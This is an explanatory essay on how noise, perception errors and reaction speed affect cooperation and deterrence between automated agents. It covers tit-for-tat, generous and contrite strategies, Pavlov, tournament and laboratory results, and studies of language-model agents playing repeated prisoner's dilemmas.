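# How Noise and Speed Degrade Signaling Between Automated Strategic Agents

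## Cooperation, threats and error between automated agents

Parties who cannot sign a binding contract can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Each can respond later to what the other does now, and that prospect may be enough to keep two sellers from undercutting each other or an army from crossing a border. Each side must be able to see roughly what the other did and respond while the response still matters. Software now does some of this observing and responding. Shops set prices with programs that track competitors' prices, companies use language models to bargain and carry out tasks, and military staffs read intelligence reports written by software. Economists and strategists developed much of the relevant theory decades earlier, for firms and states.

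### The prisoner's dilemma

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For example, pricing programs for two sellers, A and B, can each hold a high price (cooperate) or undercut the other (defect). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, with numbers that became common after the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in the 1980s.

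| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. ("Cooperation" here means cooperation between the players. The sellers' customers would much prefer that they undercut each other.)

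Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither seller gains by switching alone. A seller who switches alone from mutual defection lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either seller can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, whose equilibrium concept Flood and Dresher were testing, replied that this proved little about a single play, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game. Most later work on cooperation starts from that point.

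### Why repetition changes the answer

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, so each can reward or punish earlier moves. In theory, if two sellers know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both defect. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people instead play long games of known length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. Theorists mostly avoid the problem by assuming that there is always some chance of another round.

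The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as much as 9 now. δ can also represent the probability that the game continues, with little change to the algebra. A high δ describes a player who is patient or fairly sure of meeting the other player again.

Now suppose that both sellers follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Suppose also that each sees every move of the other perfectly. A seller who always cooperates gets 3 in every period, which is worth

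3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A seller who defects today gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains the seller 2 today and loses 2 in every later period, and those losses are worth 2δ / (1 − δ) today. At δ = 0.9 they are worth 18, far more than the gain of 2. At δ = 0.3 they are worth less than 1, so the seller cheats.

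The threat behind this result is credible because once both sellers have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone. Milder punishments can also work, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move.

The calculation shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, point out that patient players can just as easily settle into permanent defection or many other wasteful patterns, all of which are equilibria. Two pricing programs that start by undercutting each other may never stop, however patient their owners are.

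The arithmetic depended on perfect observation, which guaranteed that defection would trigger punishment and that cooperation never would. Under that assumption, grim trigger seems to do little harm, because two sellers who both follow it never have to carry out the punishment. If mistakes are possible, the same rule will eventually end cooperation even between two sellers who both want to keep it.

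### Deterrence as conditional punishment

Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit them. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling compared it to parking a car across someone's path. In *The Art of Commitment*, he described the threat as passive, with the other driver deciding whether to collide. Grim trigger has the same form, since a seller who uses it does nothing hostile and leaves the rival to decide whether the price war begins.

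A threat deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) states that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener would carry it out after a provocation minus the probability that it would carry it out without one.

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 50 if the defender retaliates. If the defender retaliates after every attack and never otherwise, the attacker would lose more than it gains, so it doesn't attack. Now suppose the defender reads the evidence badly and retaliates 90% of the time after an attack, but also 75% of the time after peaceful behavior. Attacking then raises the risk of retaliation by only 15 percentage points, an expected loss of 7.5, so it becomes worthwhile even though the defender is almost as willing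 to fight as before. With these stakes, the threat deters only if the two probabilities differ by more than 20 points. In the sellers' game under perfect observation, they differed by 100 points.

Myerson concludes that an adversary must believe in the threatener's restraint as much as in its resolve. An adversary who expects to be attacked or pressed for more concessions even after giving way may reasonably prefer to fight now. He thinks weak states have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while the most powerful states have more trouble convincing others of their restraint. When signals are noisy, the adversary must also believe that the defender can recognize when it is holding back. A defender may sincerely mean to spare anyone who holds back, but the promise is worth little if its sensors or analysts cannot tell who has done so.

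States cope with noise partly by overlooking small or doubtful incidents. Schelling observed that a country is unlikely to go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, and a vehicle that blocks the road may really have broken down. But an adversary who knows this can probe by staging a breakdown, then call it an accident if anyone objects and go further if no one does. Tolerating honest errors therefore also makes room for feigned ones, a problem that recurs in nearly every arrangement for coping with noise.

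### Errors in acting and errors in seeing

Error enters a repeated game in two main ways, and they do different damage.

An implementation error occurs when a player does something other than what it intended, and both sides see the act. For a program, "intended" just means the move its strategy would have selected had everything worked. For example, a pricing program meant to hold a price of $30 reads a corrupted cost file and posts $20. A language-model agent makes the same kind of error when it decides to accept an offer but calls the wrong software function and sends a rejection.

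A perception error occurs when a player does what it intended but the other side sees something else. For example, one company's agent might write that the parts will come on Friday, not Thursday, and the other company's agent, working from an automatic summary, might record that the parts will not come. A commander might also read an AI-written report that describes a scheduled exercise across the border as preparation for an attack.

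After an implementation error, both agents have the same record of what happened. The seller that posted $20 can detect its own price, anticipate a reaction and perhaps compensate for the error. A perception error leaves them with different records. The agent facing retaliation has no record of doing anything wrong, so it treats the retaliation as an unprovoked attack, which its own rules require it to punish.

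The commander example is realistic. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery for the US government, now circulates intelligence products generated entirely by software. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that the agency attaches a standard notice that the product "has not been touched by human hands", and that its director, Frank Whitworth, thought it important for combat commanders and the president to know this. A commander learns from the notice where the report came from, but not how often such reports are wrong or in which direction, and Myerson's subtraction depends on that information.

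### Public and private signals

Players who cannot observe one another's actions directly must rely on signals, evidence that depends partly on what the other side did and partly on chance. Who sees these signals matters a great deal.

A public signal is noisy evidence that all players see identically. When two pricing programs read the same published market price and it falls, each knows that the other saw it fall, even if neither can tell whether a rival secretly sold more or buyers lost interest. A lecture in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* (2024) uses the example of two business partners who each either work or shirk. They see only whether their joint result is good or bad, not each other's effort, and a good result is most likely when both work. If the chance of a good result is 90% when both work and 60% when one shirks, two partners who both work will still get a bad result one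 time in ten, and a partner who shirks while the other works will go undetected six times in ten. Any rule that punishes bad results will therefore sometimes punish partners who both worked, but because they see the same results, they will agree on when a punishment is due and when it ends.

A private signal is noisy evidence that only one player sees, so the others do not know what that player believes. A seller's own sales figures are an example, and they are noisy because they fall both when a rival gives secret discounts and when the week is slow. The commander's AI-written report is also private, since the other side's general does not know what is in it. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) uses a simple formal model. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player receives a good or bad signal that usually matches the other player's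 move, though noise can flip it. The other player never learns which signal it was.

When signals are private, players no longer share a record of the game. A seller who sees a bad signal and starts a price war cannot assume that its rival expected one or knows why it started. In *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2001) attributes the subject's mathematical difficulty to this lack of common information, and lists secret price-cutting, trade in goods of uncertain quality and observation errors among the situations it covers. Most dealings between automated agents probably also involve private signals, since each agent relies on its own data feed and summaries.

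### Three ways to measure speed

To call an automated agent "fast" can mean several things, and they need separate names.

Period length is how long a player must keep an action before changing it. A pricing program that can revise its prices once an hour has a period length of one hour.

Reaction lag is the time between one player's change of behavior and the moment the other can respond. If a pricing program revises its own prices hourly but collects competitors' prices only at midnight, a rival that undercuts it in the morning has most of a day before the program responds. A language-model agent that reads its messages only between tasks can't respond until it finishes its current task. Some lag remains even when players can move at any instant. For a prisoner's dilemma played in continuous time, Friedman and Oprea describe a minimum reaction time as perhaps the most obvious starting assumption.

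A decision window is the time a player has between receiving a warning and having to act on it. If an AI-written warning of a missile launch reaches a commander at 9:00 and the commander must move aircraft by 9:06, the decision window is six minutes.

Automation can lengthen or shorten the time available to respond to a threat. Software that sifts intelligence faster gives earlier warning, which lengthens it, while faster planning by the other side shortens it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an official's comparison between the US Army's targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had 2,000 people and was long a benchmark of efficiency, and a team of 20 at Fort Bragg that matched or beat its performance using two AI systems, NGA Maven and Maven Smart System. The comparison covers staff numbers but not how much time a commander has to question what the system reports.

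With perfect observation, speed helps cooperation. Suppose the two sellers can change prices only once a year, and that δ from one year to the next is 0.4. That is below the threshold of 1/2, so they cheat. If they can change prices every six months instead, the discount factor per period rises to the square root of 0.4, about 0.63, and grim trigger now sustains cooperation. Their patience hasn't changed, but a cheat gets only half a year of extra profit before the punishment starts.

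*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, which amounts to more patience, a shorter period, and a shorter lag before players receive accumulated information. The three changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring but have different effects under imperfect monitoring, so the sellers' favorable result with six-month prices may not hold when sellers observe each other through noise. A shorter period brings punishment sooner but leaves less time for evidence to accumulate before players must judge it.

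For pricing programs, language-model agents and commanders alike, the perfect-observation calculation does not show which cooperative arrangements survive errors, or whether faster reactions help or hurt those arrangements.

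## Retaliation after a mistake, and how much to forgive

Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and then copies the other side's last move. Two tit-for-tat players handle a single accidental defection badly, even though the strategy seems well suited to accidents because it punishes a defection at once and stops as soon as the other side cooperates again. Suppose that A and B have been cooperating (C) and that A defects (D) by accident in round 3.

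| Round | A | B | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D (error) | C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C | D | 0, 5 |
| 5 | D | C | 5, 0 |
| 6 | C | D | 0, 5 |

In round 4, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 5 they swap roles, and they keep swapping every round until another error occurs. Each now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. If the next error turns the defection in that round into cooperation, mutual cooperation returns. If it turns the cooperation into defection, both players defect until a third error.

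To find the long-run average, let ε be the chance that a move comes out as its opposite, and let p be the chance that a player cooperates in a given round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round if the other player cooperated and no error occurs, or if the other player defected and an error does occur:

p(next) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Once p stops changing, it must equal 1/2 for any ε between 0 and 1. Each player's move depends only on the other's previous move, so in the long run their moves in the same round are independent, and the four outcomes are equally likely. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing a coin. This agrees with the general formula in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997).

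The error rate affects only how fast this happens. The distance between p and 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε each round, so it halves in about 7 rounds with 5% errors, 34 rounds with 1% errors and 350 rounds with 0.1% errors. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels. This holds over a long relationship, but in a game of 150 rounds with 1% errors, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate about 66% of the time. Software plays rounds quickly, though, and two pricing programs that move every hour reach round 34 in a day and a half.

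Perception errors have the same effect on tit-for-tat, which responds only to the last move it saw and keeps no record of who defected first. Errors that only turn cooperation into defection are worse, because nothing then restarts cooperation and the pair ends up defecting permanently.

### How much generosity is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, trace generous tit-for-tat to his proposal. This strategy always cooperates after the other side cooperates, and cooperates with some probability g after a defection. It can therefore be lenient, by ignoring a first defection, and forgiving, by ending a run of retaliation.

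Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). The most generosity that still deters a patient partner is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out a different way of taking advantage of forgiveness. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R = 2. In the next round, it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, in which case it loses R − S = 3. The defection brings no net gain if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. A partner who always defects gets 5 when it is forgiven and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is no higher than R = 3 if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions must hold, so the limit is 1/3.

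With 5% errors, a generous player at this limit cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability (1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.05) = 0.35. When two such players meet, their long-run cooperation rate p satisfies p = 0.95p + 0.35(1 − p), which gives p = 0.875. Cooperation rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the average payoff from 2.25 to 2.86. The same method gives the results for other values of g, including the payoff to a partner who tries to defect every round or every other round.

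| Chance of forgiving (g) | Cooperation between two such players | Payoff to each | Partner who always defects | Partner who defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 2.25 | 1.33 | 2.43 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 2.67 | 1.66 | 2.57 |
| 1/3 | 87.5% | 2.86 | 2.45 | 2.90 |
| 1/2 | 91% | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 95% | 2.95 | 4.70 | 3.83 |

Forgiving one defection in ten produces more than half of the improvement in cooperation seen at g = 1/3. Beyond one in ten, cooperation rises slowly, while the rewards for exploiting it rise fast.

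At exactly 1/3, the partner who defects every other round earns 2.90, slightly more than the 2.86 from playing along. The formula ignores errors, and errors weaken the threat. Without them, a defection lowers the chance of cooperation in the next round by 67 percentage points. With 5% errors the drop is from 95% to 35%, only 60 points, because the generous player now punishes some cooperators and spares some defectors by accident. This is the same subtraction that Myerson applied to deterrent threats. In a noisy setting the safe level of generosity is therefore a little below 1/3, even though noise is the reason for being generous. (The alternating partner also beats 2.25 against plain tit-for-tat, but a partner who always tries to cooperate does better still, with 2.81. Tit-for-tat's problem is its own retaliation.)

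The repair doesn't depend on the exact value of g. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves that two players always return to mutual cooperation if their strategies look back one round, keep mutual cooperation going, leave the partner nothing to gain by deviating, and have some chance of cooperating after any defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger don't meet the last condition. The paper also notes that a departure from cooperation may be a ploy rather than an error, which is why g needs a limit.

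### Contrition and Pavlov

Generosity is slow to end retaliation, because the players have to wait until one of them forgives a defection by chance, and it treats an accident and an attack alike. Contrite tit-for-tat tracks who is at fault. Each player is in good or bad standing. A player who defects without provocation falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player in good standing may defect against one in bad standing and remain in good standing. A player using the strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is not.

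Suppose A defects by accident in round 2. A is now in bad standing, so in round 3 A cooperates while B defects, and A does not retaliate for that defection. By round 4 both are in good standing and cooperating again. A scores 5 and B scores 0 in round 2, and the scores are reversed in round 3, so each ends up with one point less than two rounds of mutual cooperation would have given.

Now suppose that both cooperate in round 2 but A sees B defect.

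| Round | A plays | B plays | A's record of the round | B's record of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | C | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 3 | D | C | A punished B, who accepted it | A defected without cause |
| 4 | C | D | B defected without cause | B punished A, who accepted it |
| 5 | D | C | A punished B, who accepted it | A defected without cause |

The alternating retaliation resumes, and each side's record shows the other as the offender every time. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the average payoff after such a mistake falls to (T + S)/2, or 2.5 here. Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it is at fault, and after a perception error neither player does. This seriously limits contrition for automated agents that rely on separate data feeds or summaries.

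Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, doesn't require the players to agree on who was at fault. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0, so it cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

| Round | After an implementation error (A, B) | After a perception error (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D (error), C | C, C (A sees B defect) |
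| 3 | D, D | D, C |
| 4 | C, C | D, D |
| 5 | C, C | C, C |

After the implementation error, A has earned 5 and repeats its defection, while B has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The perception error leads to the same two bad rounds, one round later. Both players can see mutual defection, whatever their earlier records contain, and under Pavlov they respond to it by cooperating again.

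But over those two bad rounds A earns 5 + 1 = 6, exactly what it would have earned by cooperating twice. B earns 1. A deliberate defection would have cost A nothing either. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for Pavlov to be stable when errors are rare as

T + wP < R + wR,

where w is the probability of another round and plays the part of the discount factor. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition becomes 5 + w < 3 + 3w, which would need w to be above 1. Pavlov is therefore never stable in the game used here. If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 3.5, it is stable whenever w exceeds 1/4. It also does badly against a partner who always defects, since it switches back to cooperation every other round. The defector then averages 3, as much as an honest partner would get.

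Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant, Prudent Pavlov, that resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error, and it is stable when R + wR + w²R > T + wP + w²P. For the payoffs here, that means w + w² > 1, or w above about 0.62. Because the punishment lasts longer, one accidental error lowers the pair's total payoff by 9 points, compared with 5 under ordinary Pavlov.

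The results above assume that the players move at the same time. Agents that exchange messages or offers usually take turns, which changes the results. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that in a strictly alternating game, one error sends two Pavlov players into a repeating six-turn cycle with only two cooperative moves. Two tit-for-tat players fall straight into mutual defection. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that when players alternate and make errors, every stable cooperative strategy with a one-round memory must randomize after mutual defection. A designer considering Pavlov for its quick recovery should therefore first check whether the agents take turns.

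### Tournaments with noise

Tit-for-tat owes much of its fame to winning two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, in which submitted programs played one another without errors. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code for the second tournament running again and repeated it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program played much like tit-for-tat but had routines for escaping alternating retaliation and mutual defection. Such routines are rarely needed when the programs are mostly cooperative and make no errors. Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field was especially favorable to tit-for-tat, and that several lesser-known entries do well in more varied fields and under noise.

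Tit-for-tat does worse as errors increase. According to Au and Nau, it still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception. In a rerun of the second tournament with a 10% chance, it finished sixth out of 21.

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a new tournament to find out which strategies cope with noise. Tit-for-tat performed rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. That definition is broader than a fixed chance of forgiving a defection, but the lesson is the same as in the calculation above. Strict reciprocators keep retaliating after an accidental defection, but the retaliation dies out if a player returns slightly more cooperation than it receives.

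*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, theoretical analysis and simulations in which successful strategies become more common. The noise consisted of implementation errors. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust.

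The dependence on the other players makes sense because contrition repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes. If a partner makes a mistake and then retaliates against the punishment, the contrite player is back in a feud that generosity would have ended sooner. The software posted with the University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems' *Coping With Noise* (1996) implements the strategies from Axelrod's second tournament. Those strategies were written for a game without errors, so the software provides a ready-made population of players not adapted to noise.

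Boerlijst and colleagues found similar support for contrition in simulated evolution. They started 100 populations with only permanent defectors and set the temptation payoff at 5.5. Contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it took over in 79 of them. Those simulations also included only implementation errors, so they did not test the contrite strategies against the kind of mistake that defeats them.

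### What people do when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested 384 people at Harvard. In each round, a player could give up 2 points so that the other player gained more than 2. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most treatments, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw their partner's move only after any reversal and weren't told which move the partner had intended.

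The researchers varied the benefit in four treatments and the error rate in two more. The table shows their results for the last four games of each session. Leniency is the share of players who kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection, and forgiveness is the share who went back to cooperating after they had started to punish.

| Benefit divided by cost | Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
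|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | under 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

At a ratio of 1.5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated least in that treatment. The other treatments allow cooperative equilibria. With a ratio of 4, an error rate of 1/16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, apparently because people were more lenient. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. At an error rate of 1/8, cooperation fell clearly. Leniency was also somewhat lower than at 1/16, which the researchers call surprising and do not explain.

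Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies people had used. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections in a row before retaliating. Some punished for a round or two, and others never cooperated again. Hardly anyone used plain tit-for-tat, and the researchers found no sign of Pavlov, even at a ratio of 4, where it is an equilibrium.

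In each of the three treatments that allowed cooperation, the best strategy in use, given what the other participants were doing, was a lenient one. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, had an expected payoff of 29.67 per game, compared with 29.01 for tit-for-tat, 25.36 for Pavlov, 23.99 for grim trigger and 21.04 for permanent defection. Leniency added only about 2% over tit-for-tat, and most of the gain came from not giving up on the partner for good. At a ratio of 1.5, permanent defection earned the most.

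Tit-for-two-tats is not an equilibrium in any of the treatments. A partner who defects every other round never triggers retaliation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no errors, that partner would average 4 and the lenient player 1.5. At a ratio of 4, opening with a defection and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have beaten every strategy people used, though only by 0.2%, and nobody seems to have found it. Games averaged about eight rounds and participants had little time to learn, so leniency may have succeeded partly because few players exploited it. A program that can test thousands of variations would probably find ways to exploit leniency sooner.

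One lenient strategy did hold up against deliberate deviation. It cooperates until two consecutive rounds contain a defection by either player, and then defects forever. Without errors it would be easy to exploit, because a single defection goes unpunished. Errors, which ruin tit-for-tat, make this strategy safer, because a player who defects once risks an accidental defection in the next round ending cooperation for good. At a ratio of 4, Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that the strategy is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%.

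### Working out whether a defection was an accident

A lenient player forgives the first defection without asking what caused it. Au and Nau, computer scientists at the University of Maryland, built a program that tries to identify the cause. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) illustrates the idea with a British officer's story from the First World War. During an informal truce, a German salvo landed near the British trench, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologize and blame the Prussian artillery. The British could believe him because the infantry opposite had behaved peacefully until then.

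Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, starts with a guess about the other player's strategy, such as tit-for-tat. During the game it builds a short list of rules, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates", and estimates how often each one holds. A rule counts as firm if it has held without exception recently. When the other player breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule for now and treats the move as an accident. If the same violation recurs several times in a short period, the program replaces the firm rule with a probability. It chooses its own moves by searching ahead through the game, using its current rules to predict the other player's replies.

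Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 competition with 165 programs and a 10% error rate. All nine finished in the top 25, and the best came third. The two programs that beat it each had teammates designed to feed it points, and both teams' average scores were lower than the score of any of the nine. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

The competition's errors were harder to handle than those in the Harvard experiment. An error changed a player's move and the payoffs, but that player was not told. Its record then differed from its partner's, much as it would after a perception error, so a contrite program would not have detected the mistake it needed to make up for. The Derived Belief Strategy could still cope when a tit-for-tat partner retaliated once for such a mistake, because it treated the retaliation as an accident and did not retaliate in turn.

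The method depends on having a predictable partner. Au and Nau note that many programs in these competitions follow fixed rules, which makes deviations easy to spot. The program would have fewer firm rules to check against if its partner randomized or, as a language model may, changed its behavior with the wording of its instructions. The program also responds more slowly when a partner really does change its policy. Au and Nau accept that delay because they found mutual defection hard to escape once it had begun. But a partner that knew how many violations the program overlooks could presumably space its defections to stay under the limit, much like Schelling's driver who stages a breakdown to see what happens.

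### No rule is best against every population

No strategy can do best against every opponent. The best first move against a player who always defects is to defect, but a patient player should cooperate with one who uses grim trigger. A player must make that move before having any evidence about which opponent it faces. Neill proves the corresponding result for tournaments, where no fixed strategy does best against every possible set of opponents.

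Neill still sees a point in searching for good strategies. A player who knows nothing about its opponents can still prefer a strategy that cooperates with copies of itself, resists defectors and takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. He found strategies with longer memories that meet all three requirements under noise in the alternating game and also score well in tournaments. The third requirement suits a tournament contestant better than a company that wants to keep its suppliers, so anyone choosing a strategy for an automated agent would have to decide whether the agent should exploit unconditional cooperators.

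Forgiveness can also creep upward in a population where everyone cooperates and defections are rare, because a player who forgives everything does about as well as one who forgives a third of the time. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members copy successful strategies and occasionally try random new ones. Cooperation typically broke down because reciprocating strategies had drifted into being too lenient, which allowed defectors to spread.

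Small populations alternated between cooperation and defection. In populations of 1,000 with strong selection, cooperation lasted nearly all the time if between 0.5% and 5% of players tried a new strategy at each step, even when helpers gave up almost as much as recipients gained. Nowak attributes this to diversity, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation. If most firms in a market ran the same vendor's pricing or negotiating software, the market would lack that diversity, and its members could become too forgiving together without noticing a loss until a defector arrived.

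## How language-model agents respond to errors and betrayals

The tournament strategies were fixed programs, and the errors came from outside, when a computer flipped a move. A language-model agent usually has no written rule for choosing moves. It receives the payoffs and the history of play as text and generates its next move as text, with some randomness in the wording, so two copies with the same history may move differently. Such an agent may therefore add its own noise to a game, on top of any noise from outside.

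### How much noise the models add

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a total of 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with no moves flipped. They compared each agent's ten moves with four simple rules (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and Pavlov), took the rule that fit best and counted the rounds in which the agent departed from it. Dividing the average count by ten gives a departure rate per round.

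The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often an agent cooperated if its partner, or the agent itself, had cooperated in the previous round instead of defecting.

| Model | Departure rate | Effect of partner's last move | Effect of own last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 | 24 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 17 | 57 |
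| Qwen3 235B | 0.074 | −10 | 75 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 | 19 | 69 |

If these were true error rates, they would quickly ruin strict reciprocity. For two tit-for-tat players who start out cooperating, the chance that each cooperates would fall to 75%, halfway to random play, in four or five rounds at an error rate of 0.073 and in just over one round at 0.212.

But a departure may not be an error. An agent that cooperates nine times and then defects in what it knows is the last round has made no mistake, yet it scores 0.1. Han and colleagues warn that end-game reasoning and sensitivity to the prompt both produce departures. The measure can also understate randomness, because it compares each agent with whichever of four rules fits its play best. An agent that tossed a coin every round would depart from its best-fitting rule in only slightly more than three rounds in ten. The two departures in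 ten for Claude Haiku and GPT Nano are therefore closer to coin-tossing than they look.

A low rate also doesn't mean that an agent reciprocates reliably. In about 60% of their games, Qwen and Grok agents made the same move in all ten rounds. Such a game fits a rule perfectly, whether or not the agent would have responded to a defection.

Two checks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite give more direct evidence about randomness. The model gave a readable answer on the first attempt in all 40,000 decisions, so none of its departures came from garbled replies. When the researchers reran four of its conditions, average cooperation changed by less than four percentage points. Averages can be this stable even if individual moves are hard to predict.

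The third column matters more to a partner deciding whether to defect. Under Molander's formula for safe generosity, a player with this game's payoffs can forgive at most two defections in three, so a defection has to lower the chance of cooperation in the next round by at least 33 percentage points to deter a patient partner. Cooperation did not fall that far in any of the five models, and Qwen cooperated slightly more after a defection. These figures are averages over very different prompts, and an agent may retaliate later than the next round, but none of the models played anything like tit-for-tat.

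### Strategies written in advance

One way to remove the randomness is to have the model write a complete strategy beforehand and run it as ordinary code. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, tried this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly, the "refine" prompt had the model criticize and rewrite its first answer, and the "prose" prompt began with a scenario such as a trade negotiation and avoided game-theory terms.

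GPT-4o turned all the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The table shows the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies played each other.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, no noise | GPT-4o, 10% noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
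| Default | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this error rate, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25, and two generous players who forgive a third of defections average 2.74. GPT-4o's default strategies scored between the two. Claude's did worse than plain tit-for-tat, even though the researchers had asked for cooperative strategies. One possible reason is that Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals. Random flips put one side behind, so a program that retaliates when it is behind will keep retaliating.

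Claude's strategies lost much less under the prose prompt. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic scenario helped the model allow for accidents.

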